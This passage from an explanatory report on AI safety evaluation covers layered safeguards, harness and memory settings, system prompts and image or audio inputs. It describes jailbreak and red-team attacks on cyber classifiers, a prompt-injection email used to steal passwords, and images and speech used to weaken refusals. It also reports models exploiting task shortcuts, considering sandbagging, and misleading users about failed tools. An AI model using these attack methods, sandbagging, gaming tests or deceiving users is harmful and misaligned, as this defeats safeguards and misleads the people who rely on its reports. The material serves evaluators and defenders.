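P(both miss) = average of m₁ × average of m₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂).

The covariance is positive when the requests that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other. If we treat the model's compliance rate as the first layer's miss rate, the covariance accounts for about 2.7 of the 3 percentage points in the example. Attackers increase it by searching for requests that get past both layers.

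The way the layers connect also affects how many attacks get through. In Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the classifier sees only the conversations that the probe has flagged, so an attack is blocked only if both catch it. Suppose the probe flags 98% of harmful conversations and the classifier blocks 99% of those. Together they stop about 97% and miss about 3%. Multiplying the two miss rates, 2% and 1%, would give 0.02%, which is about 150 times too low. The classifier can keep the probe's false alarms from blocking harmless users, but it can't catch attacks that the probe missed.

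### Three configurations, three claims

| Test configuration | What it measures | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no filters | What the model can do without refusing | Capability, including what someone with stolen weights could obtain |
| Safety-trained model, no filters | The compliance rate c | The model's own behaviour, such as an exempt customer would see |
| Full production system | The harm rate h | Protection on the tested surface at the time of the test |

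Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in three setups. Experts who tested its usefulness for biological weapons mostly worked with an early helpful-only version. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's hacking skill with the safeguards off, and tested how well Fable 5 or a similar system resisted jailbreaks with them on.

A helpful-only test can still underestimate capability. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It also did not directly compare that version's skills with the final model's. Anthropic concluded that neither problem changed its overall assessment.

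Filters cause a much larger underestimate if an evaluator leaves them on during a capability test. In one hacking test, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic did not publish a separate score for Fable 5, which hands such tasks to Opus 4.8. An outside evaluator who ran the test through the chat app would probably have found a success rate near 9% and underestimated the model about tenfold. An ordinary user who didn't evade the filters would be limited to that lower rate, but an exempt partner or someone who stole the model would not.

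Another hacking test, ExploitBench, can be used to measure both a model's capability and the filters around it. Mythos 5 made 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. When it worked without prompting to continue, it gained full control in more than half of the test environments. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If these attempts are typical, the filters miss about 0.7% of them. But the model might have made useful progress before it was flagged, and the test did not include users trying to hide what they were doing.

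Whether filters affect a safety score depends on the topics in the test. Anthropic sent Mythos 5 and Fable 5 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5, without its deployment safeguards, gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, with classifiers and model switching active, did so 96.94% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Most of those policy areas presumably lay outside the classifiers' coverage. In a different audit, an AI investigator spent about 440 sessions trying to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, and requests fell back to an Opus model in over half of the conversations. An evaluator who saw only the first result could have concluded that the filters had little effect.

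### Attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic asked several outside groups to attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill. The most serious outcome would have been a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks.

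| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions within hours; later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete ones |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
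| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days across two approaches | One working Firefox attack and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

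The unnamed partner and UK AISI both tested the launch version with single questions. The partner used a fixed list of known jailbreaks, which a developer can prepare for, and found no compliance. UK AISI's testers developed a new jailbreak and got past the safeguards within hours. The partner's score of zero is good evidence about attackers who copy methods from the internet. UK AISI's result is better evidence about skilled attackers, although the institute described it as interim and warned against comparing products by the time taken to break them.

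The public bounty's 100,000 attempts are indirect evidence about Fable 5, because participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by a probe trained on that model. Participants in both bounties lacked API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, which made automated attacks difficult.

In Anthropic's internal test, an attacking AI model had up to 400 turns to get a target to complete a cyber task, and could rewind or restart after a block. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ in both their models and their filters, so the fall from 57% to 5% doesn't measure the filters alone. Running the same attacker against Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards, which Anthropic had already built for the bounty, would have come closer to isolating the filters' effect.

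None of these tests gives separate values for c and m or measures how often the layers fail on the same requests. They are still fairly strong evidence that misusing the complete system took more time and skill than misusing its predecessors. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand attacks by top experts for several days, which is a claim about how much time and effort an attack takes.

People soon disagreed about how much a bypass would help an attacker. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had seen the Amazon report through Anthropic,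 told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* raises the broader concern that, because Anthropic had itself judged the unprotected model too dangerous for public release, easily bypassed filters would leave the public version with much the same risk.

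Both arguments can be correct, because h counts every harmful answer equally. An answer that a freely available model would also give matters little in practice, while one new attack on widely used software could matter more than a thousand such answers. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds no ability beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its success rate.

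Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and attackers can use others. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 first shipped with another safeguard that did not block anything. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card that it would degrade answers to requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic later removed the passage, but the blogger Simon Willison (2026) preserved it. The passage's examples included the design of training pipelines, large-scale training infrastructure and AI chips. Unlike the cyber and biology safeguards, this one did not notify the user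 or switch to another model.

Anthropic listed three methods it might use for the safeguard. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the developer can apply to selected requests. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

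Anthropic's stated reason was that capable models can speed up the development of their successors. As quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company worried that Claude could help other developers build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards, but was uncertain how severe the risk was. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. The company argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it.

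Researchers objected at once, especially to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it "shockingly hostile". On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". By June 11 it had revised the system card. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each block.

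In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic's developer account explained why the company had originally hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so the developer needs time to make it robust. Anthropic believed that it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms. It warned that the change might bring more false alarms while it refined the visible version. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

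An outside tester could not have distinguished this safeguard from lower ability. If Fable 5 gave a poor plan for a training pipeline, the model might have lacked the skill, or Anthropic might have weakened the answer. The tester would see the same text either way, with no refusal, block notice or change of model to indicate the cause. Repeating the question would measure the poor performance more precisely but wouldn't explain it. Strong answers on nearby topics wouldn't identify the cause either, because models often have uneven skills. The tester would have needed access to the same model without the intervention, or a record from Anthropic of which requests it had altered.

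A general test would probably have missed the safeguard. With 0.03% of requests affected, a random sample of 1,000 prompts from ordinary traffic has about a 74% chance of including none of them. A test aimed at AI research would have triggered the safeguard more often, and would then have underestimated how much the underlying model could speed up that research. Developers and evaluators set danger thresholds for this ability, so a hidden safeguard of this kind could make a model look further from a threshold than it was.

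In the revised system card, Anthropic still reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. It monitored the prototypes for signs of distress in the model and says the launched version did not increase apparent distress. The failures caused by the prototypes would have made the model look worse at reasoning to an outside evaluator.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the episode conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or be open about where it isn't doing so. Training can also leave gaps in a model's abilities that users can't see, but those gaps are in the weights and affect everyone, whereas a developer can apply an intervention like this one to a single topic or person and withdraw it the next day. Forethought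 proposes that companies publish a "system spec" covering the whole product and pledge not to degrade or alter answers through undisclosed interventions. Until outsiders can verify such a pledge, it would depend largely on employees reporting violations. In this case, testers learned of the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

### What evaluators need to know about the filters

A test report should identify which filters were on and their versions, because developers adjust filters between model releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. If the removed blocks were all false alarms, the harm rate would not have changed. If some had stopped harmful requests, m would have risen, and for a model like product B's, each extra percentage point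 of m adds half a percentage point to the harm rate.

Evaluators also need to know what the filters cover in more detail than a word like "cybersecurity" provides. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers should block phishing that delivers malware but don't cover scams without malware, which other classifiers may catch. The cyber classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. A refusal to look for a simple software flaw may therefore result from this margin and reveal little about the model's own caution. Kale and colleagues note that developers typically describe their safety mechanisms only in general terms, and some of the detail may have to stay confidential.

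How to score a result depends on what the filter does when triggered. It may block the request, pass it to another model, cut off the answer, or weaken the answer without notice. Evaluators can account for the first three if the product labels them. Without labels, they may mistake a filter's block for the model's own refusal and overestimate the model's caution.

The developer should disclose which customers are exempt from which filters, and whether the product they use has the same name as the standard one. The evaluator's account may also be treated differently. The developer might relax the filters on that account so that testing can continue, or tighten them after a run of harmful prompts. The score would then apply to a configuration that ordinary users never encounter.

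## How do tools, system prompts and harnesses change the result?

A language model only produces text. To break into a network or delete a file, it needs a harness to turn that text into actions and return the results. An evaluator who changes the harness can get a very different score from the same model and filters.

### How a harness runs a model

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find a way into a practice network. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the task and a description of each available tool, such as a command line. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its input, for example a command to scan for reachable machines. The harness checks that the model is allowed to use the tool, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next call.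 This repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on turns, time, money or tokens (the word fragments models read and write).

A missing tool can hide a dangerous ability. Without a command line, a model that could carry out an attack can only describe one. Tools can also make a model look more capable than it is. In a coding test, a model that can read the project's history may find the correct fix there and copy it. METR, an evaluation organisation, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded those successes.

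Retries have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose an attack has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, and the harness allows r tries per step. If the tries are independent and the model can tell when one has failed, the whole attack succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − q)ʳ)ⁿ.

The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps. A model with a 90% chance of getting each step right on any one try would complete all 32 in 3% of runs if it had one try per step, and in 72% if it had two. Real steps vary in difficulty and some errors can't be undone, so the true effect of a second try is probably smaller.

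A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task produces more than fits. Some harnesses delete the oldest messages (truncation), while others replace earlier material with a summary (compaction). Harnesses also differ in whether they keep the model's private reasoning after each action. A model that loses a password it found an hour earlier may fail at an attack it could otherwise finish. Lost information can also make a model more dangerous, for instance if a summary leaves out the user's instruction not to touch certain files. A short test would miss this problem because it would end before the harness had to summarize anything.

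OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction, and concluded that testing without it would understate what some models can do. Memory can also help people attack safeguards. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's protections, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns, even after blocks. A tester entering the jailbreak by hand might have given up after a few blocks.

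### One model, two memories

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It measures reasoning, not safety, but it has produced some of the clearest published evidence on memory settings because testers ran the same models on it with different harnesses.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and compaction switched on, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about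 a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, as described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the tester cannot read, and uses compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

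| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by 24 points in the Standard harness but by less than 2 points in the adapter harness, so an evaluator can't measure the effect of effort in one harness and assume it holds in every other. The weaker Standard setup also cost more at medium effort, about $48,000 compared with about $19,000 for the adapter run, so a tester with a fixed budget might have seen an even wider gap.

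*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's November figure for the same model on the standard setup was 70.3%.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score probably reflects both its harness and a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3%. The two results come from different sets of games, but a gap of about 60 points is hard to explain unless Astra is also a much better player. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score without naming the harness in the same sentence. The headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far the other way by crediting only the harness.

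If the games had tested hacking, the choice of harness could have determined whether the model crossed a danger threshold. An evaluator using the Standard harness at medium effort would have reported 39%, while an attacker could have reached 98% with settings that OpenAI recommends to its API customers.

### What a larger budget buys

The token budget limits how long the harness keeps the loop running. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in the UK institute's simulated networks improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI recommends describing it as performance under a particular harness and budget.

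Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's estimate that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit". That limit is a fortieth of the largest budget in the network tests, so the estimated lengths could be considerably too short. The growth rate could be too high or too low, depending on whether newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

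Cost per success is often more informative than the success rate. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who can keep trying should expect to pay an average of C/p per success. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, or about 3.3 attempts per success. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These averages show progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but partial progress is of little use to an attacker who needs to complete the last step.

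The C/p figure also holds only if failure has no other consequences. The AI Security Institute noted that its simulated networks at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed first attempt could make the second one much harder.

### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's later test, Zero Energy, shows how stating the test conditions helps readers interpret a result. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with a security firm, gave it stronger defences than The Last Ones, and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

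Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The headline's five hours refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Succeeding in all 12 runs is strong evidence of reliability, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would do so about one time in twenty.

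The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which suits a claim about capability but provides little evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people seeking broader access.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. A successful run shows that the model could find and use a route through the defences. It does not show whether the model could have done so unnoticed, or kept its access once someone started looking.

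A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The error is unlikely to explain the difference between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access.

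Other conditions may have limited the models. They had no internet access, so they could not look up a known flaw or download a tool. Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. It also reports that the institute regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was smaller than most corporate ones, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

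### Protections in the tool layer

A harness can also make a system safer. Permissions limit what each tool may do, for example by letting the model read a mailbox but not send from it. Confirmation steps make the harness pause until the user approves an action. Isolation runs the model's commands in a sealed environment, often without a network connection, to keep mistakes from spreading. These protections work even when the model makes a bad choice, but a test of the model alone leaves them out.

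OpenAI's GPT-5 had a protection of this kind when it launched in August 2025. ChatGPT could read private material through connectors to services such as email. An attacker might send the user an email with hidden instructions to find a password and open a web address containing it, which would send the password to the attacker's server. To prevent this, OpenAI switched the browsing tool to stored copies of web pages as soon as the model had used a connector. The model could still follow the email's instructions, but the browsing tool would no longer contact the attacker's site.

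The switch covered only browsing. If a business gave the same model a tool for sending messages, an attacker could try to use that tool instead, and the business would need a separate protection for it. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT and found no leaked passwords would have good evidence about ChatGPT's combination of tools, but much weaker evidence about an agent another company built on the same model.

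In a simple case, the chance that a malicious instruction causes harm is the chance that the model obeys it multiplied by the chance that the tools then let the harmful action through. Suppose a model obeys 2% of malicious instructions. If it can only read and summarise web pages, the second chance is close to zero for data theft, although the summary may mislead the user. If it can send email without asking for approval, the second chance may be close to one, and nearly 2% of the attacks could end in stolen data.

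A new set of tools can also change o, because the instructions arrive in a different form that the model may have had less practice ignoring. OpenAI tested GPT-5 separately on malicious instructions in web pages, in the outputs of other tools and in coding tasks. Fable 5.1's results differed widely between the coding tests and the benchmark of known attacks, although the attacks and the answering models differed as well as the tools.

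Confirmation steps are hard to test because the result depends on what the user does. Suppose a model proposes a harmful action in 5% of attacks, and users approve 40% of those proposals without reading them carefully. The harm rate is then 2%. In an automated test, the measured rate would be 5% if the simulated user approves everything and zero if it rejects everything. Evaluators need to state how their simulated user responded and, preferably, how often real users click "approve".

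Faulty tools can reveal behaviour that tests with working tools would miss. OpenAI disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, then checked whether models admitted the problem. GPT-5's reasoning model misled the user in 11% of these tests, compared with 61% for the older o3. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce a product's memory, guardrails and connections to outside services, and treats tools that fail or return malformed output as a risk to test. It suggests testing the parts separately when data leaks, to find out whether the tool or the final answer released it, because the two faults need different fixes.

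### Safety in the system prompt

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting its system prompt, which is much quicker than retraining. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports regressions in how the model handled suicide and self-harm, and says it largely addressed them through the system prompt of its chat app, claude.ai. A good score in the app would therefore be evidence about the model and the prompt together.

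A fix made in the claude.ai system prompt may not reach people who use the same model elsewhere. A company that builds a companionship or tutoring app through the API normally writes its own system prompt, which might cover tone and homework but not self-harm. Unless Anthropic gives API customers the relevant instructions or adds them automatically, the app's users could still encounter the behaviour the fix was meant to correct. Evaluators can check by running the same conversations with the claude.ai prompt, with no prompt and with a typical customer's prompt. If harmful answers rose from 1% to 4% without the claude.ai prompt, for example, API customers would need to know that a prompt they did not have was preventing three-quarters of those failures on claude.ai.

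After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI withdrew the update and adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. But it noted that system prompts affect a model's outputs less than further training does, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them to fix behaviour. For GPT-5, OpenAI trained against flattery directly, and the flattery score in its fixed test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast GPT-5 model. Training also changes the model's weights, so the change is present wherever the model is used.

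A protective prompt works only if the model gives it priority over conflicting instructions. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages, then messages from the business using the API, then messages from the user. It tests this by having a simulated user try to extract a secret from the system prompt or make the model say "access granted" when the prompt forbids it. The fast GPT-5 model did worse on these tests than its predecessor. An evaluator who knows the wording of a prompt still has to test whether a persistent user can get the model to ignore it.

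### Should every model get the same harness?

If each developer chooses the harness for its own model, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model or more spending. ARC Prize kept its harness generic because it reasoned that a simple setup exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer. METR uses a small set of shared harnesses. When it moved to new testing software and a larger set of tasks, it retested models so that readers would not mistake a change in the setup for a change in ability.

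A uniform harness can still favour one model over another. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions that were rare in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's models already had. Sol's official score of 7.8% was far below Opus 5's record of 30.2%, but its score with OpenAI's own setup was higher, at 38.3%. Comparing that 38.3% with the other two scores is doubtful, because OpenAI used the public games, on which Sol had also scored above 7.8% with the official harness.

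François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed excluding harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and allowing general settings that any API customer can use. He accepted that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

For a ranking, Chollet's rule seems a reasonable compromise, and publishing results from both kinds of harness, as ARC Prize did for Astra, is better still. In a test for dangerous capability, fairness between companies is no reason to limit a model to a weaker harness, because attackers will use whatever harness works best for them, including one built for a single task. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate why Sol scored so poorly at puzzle games. But a developer has less reason to look for a fault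 in the harness when a low score keeps its model below a danger threshold, so outside evaluators may have to do that work themselves.

### What evaluators need to know and report

When evaluators build the harness themselves, as they often do, they already know many of the relevant facts and only have to publish them. OpenAI recommends reporting the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness and the safeguards, along with limits on turns, tokens, retries, time and cost. Evaluators should also report how the harness handled long conversations, because truncation and compaction can produce very different scores under the same token limit. For simulated attacks, readers also need to know the starting access, the state of the network connection and whether anyone was defending.

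Other facts have to come from the developer. An outsider can't tell from a poor score whether a model works badly without its earlier reasoning, or which settings the developer uses in its own products. OpenAI says it now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex. This is a useful minimum, but an evaluator who relied only on the developer's advice would miss any better method the developer hasn't found or has chosen not to share.

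To assess claims about a product's safety, evaluators need the developer to provide the system prompt on each surface, or at least its safety instructions and a way to test without them. They also need a list of the tools with their permissions, the actions that require confirmation, and any rule that changes a tool's behaviour partway through a session. GPT-5's browsing tool, for example, switched from live to stored web pages after a connector was used, and a tester who had tried it only before then would have had no reason to suspect the change.

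## What must evaluators know about how images and audio enter the system?

Many AI products accept images, audio and video as well as typed text. An evaluator who tests only typed requests does not measure how the product handles the other inputs, which may have weaker protection. The difference in protection depends partly on how the product converts images and audio into a form a language model can process.

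### Encoders and transcripts

In the encoder design, a neural network divides a picture into patches, or a recording into short stretches, and turns each piece into a vector (a list of numbers). A small connecting layer then maps these vectors into the language model's input space. In its simplest form it computes

eᵢ = W zᵢ + b,

where zᵢ is the encoder's vector for piece i, and W and b are numbers learned in training. The result, eᵢ, has the same length as the vectors that represent typed text, so the model can read the picture and the user's words as one sequence.

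In the transcription design, a separate system writes down what a speaker said or describes what a picture shows, and the language model receives only that text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speech models, notes that this design remains common because it works with existing text models, although it discards acoustic information.

Information lost when speech is transcribed can lead the model to misinterpret the user's request. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) compared GPT-Realtime, which takes in speech directly, with a pipeline that joined the same underlying language model to OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. When speakers corrected themselves partway through a request, the pipeline scored 0.176 and GPT-Realtime scored 0.588. Models that take in speech directly also make mistakes. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026),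 one identified the task correctly but mistook "rap" for "rock".

A transcript also leaves out who is speaking. In *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a child's voice asks how to drill holes in a wall, but the same written words could come from an adult. The encoder design lets the model receive the sound of the voice, but the model may not act on it. Gemini 3 Pro recognised a child's voice 83.1% of the time when asked directly, yet took the speaker's age into account in only 39.5% of its answers. When told in writing that the speaker was a child, it did so in 85%.

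Under the transcription design, a text-only safety score is a reasonable guide to how the system handles spoken requests if the transcripts are accurate and the danger is in the words. Evaluators can't always tell from a product's behaviour which design it uses. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that Ultravox, a direct speech model, behaved almost exactly like a matched transcription pipeline, while another direct model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently.

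### Why refusals may not carry over

When an encoder processes images or audio, the language model receives vectors that typed text might never produce. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), developers usually rely on the language model's text-based refusal training, because harmful examples with images or sound are much harder to collect.

*MMAligner* (2026) describes how a model can fail to refuse harmful requests that include more than text. Harmful typed requests mostly produce internal activity on the side of a boundary where the model refuses. When harmful requests include other kinds of input, the activity tends to fall on the other side. The boundary still works and the model can still refuse, but it doesn't treat these requests as ones to refuse.

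Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the neurons responsible for refusals in ten vision-language models. An average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, strongly influenced refusals of typed requests, and disabling them cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful images, the researchers found at most nine such neurons, and disabling those had no consistent effect. The pattern held both for models built by adding an encoder to a finished language model and for models their developers describe as natively multimodal.

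The same researchers showed each model an image and asked how to do the activity in it. The models refused 62% to 100% of the time when the image contained harmful text, but 10% to 93% of the time when it showed a harmful scene. The models seem to recognise danger largely through words in the picture. An evaluator who tests only pictures of text could overestimate how cautious a model is with photographs.

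Text and images are only partly separate. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* found that refusal signals extracted from text alone also work, to some extent, on other inputs.

### The same request in different forms

Earlier benchmarks, such as MM-SafetyBench in 2024, tested whether images could weaken refusals. Researchers have to send the same request in each form to measure how much the form matters. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) did this with 100 samples and three reasoning models, each given a simple written safety instruction. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms and counted only the tests in which a model had understood the input. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

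| Model | Study | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | *Safe in Its Own Words* | 0.0% | 51.5% | not tested |
| R1-OneVision | *Safe in Its Own Words* | 25.3% | 39.2% | not tested |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | *Safe in Its Own Words* | 2.0% | 21.0% | not tested |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Pan and colleagues | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% |

With 100 samples, the gap for R1-OneVision is only about twice its standard error, but the other gaps are too large to be due to chance. They are also larger than some studies find. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that moving whole instructions into images raised success rates by an average of 3.7 to 9.3 points across three model families.

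Pan and colleagues then gave MiniCPM-o-2.6 further safety training. Training on text alone cut the rate of harmful answers to 5.7% for typed requests, and training on images with text cut it to 5.6%. An evaluator who typed every request would have judged the two methods equally good. But when requests were sent as images, the model trained on text alone still gave harmful answers 40.5% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the model trained on images with text.

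Even an image with nothing in it can change the result. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings, counting a model's reasoning mode on and off as separate settings. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, its refusal threshold is

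c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything. The difference d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well it tells the two kinds of request apart.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 20.9% to 4.8%. Its ability to distinguish the two kinds of request (d′) therefore stayed at about 1.1, while its threshold for refusing (c) rose from roughly 0.26 to 1.1.

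Zhang and colleagues say this contradicts the conclusion of Li and colleagues that refusal depends primarily on the text, but the text can be the main influence even if the image moves a score by 30 points in some models. In Li and colleagues' tests, changing a typed request from harmless to harmful raised refusals by 78 to 97 points, while adding a blank image to a harmful request changed them by 10 points at most. Most of their models already refused over 90% of the harmful requests, which left little room for an increase. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of the blank image in the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models, so the problem may be shrinking.

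The results for speech are more mixed. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers reading harmful or stereotyped statements in five languages and tested eight models. Overall, the odds of a harmful or borderline answer were about 2.6 times as high for speech as for text alone. If the rate for text were 5%, the rate for speech would be about 12%. Attaching a silent recording to a typed request also multiplied the odds by about 1.7. The researchers attribute the effect of the silent recording to the openly released models, not to the three proprietary ones.

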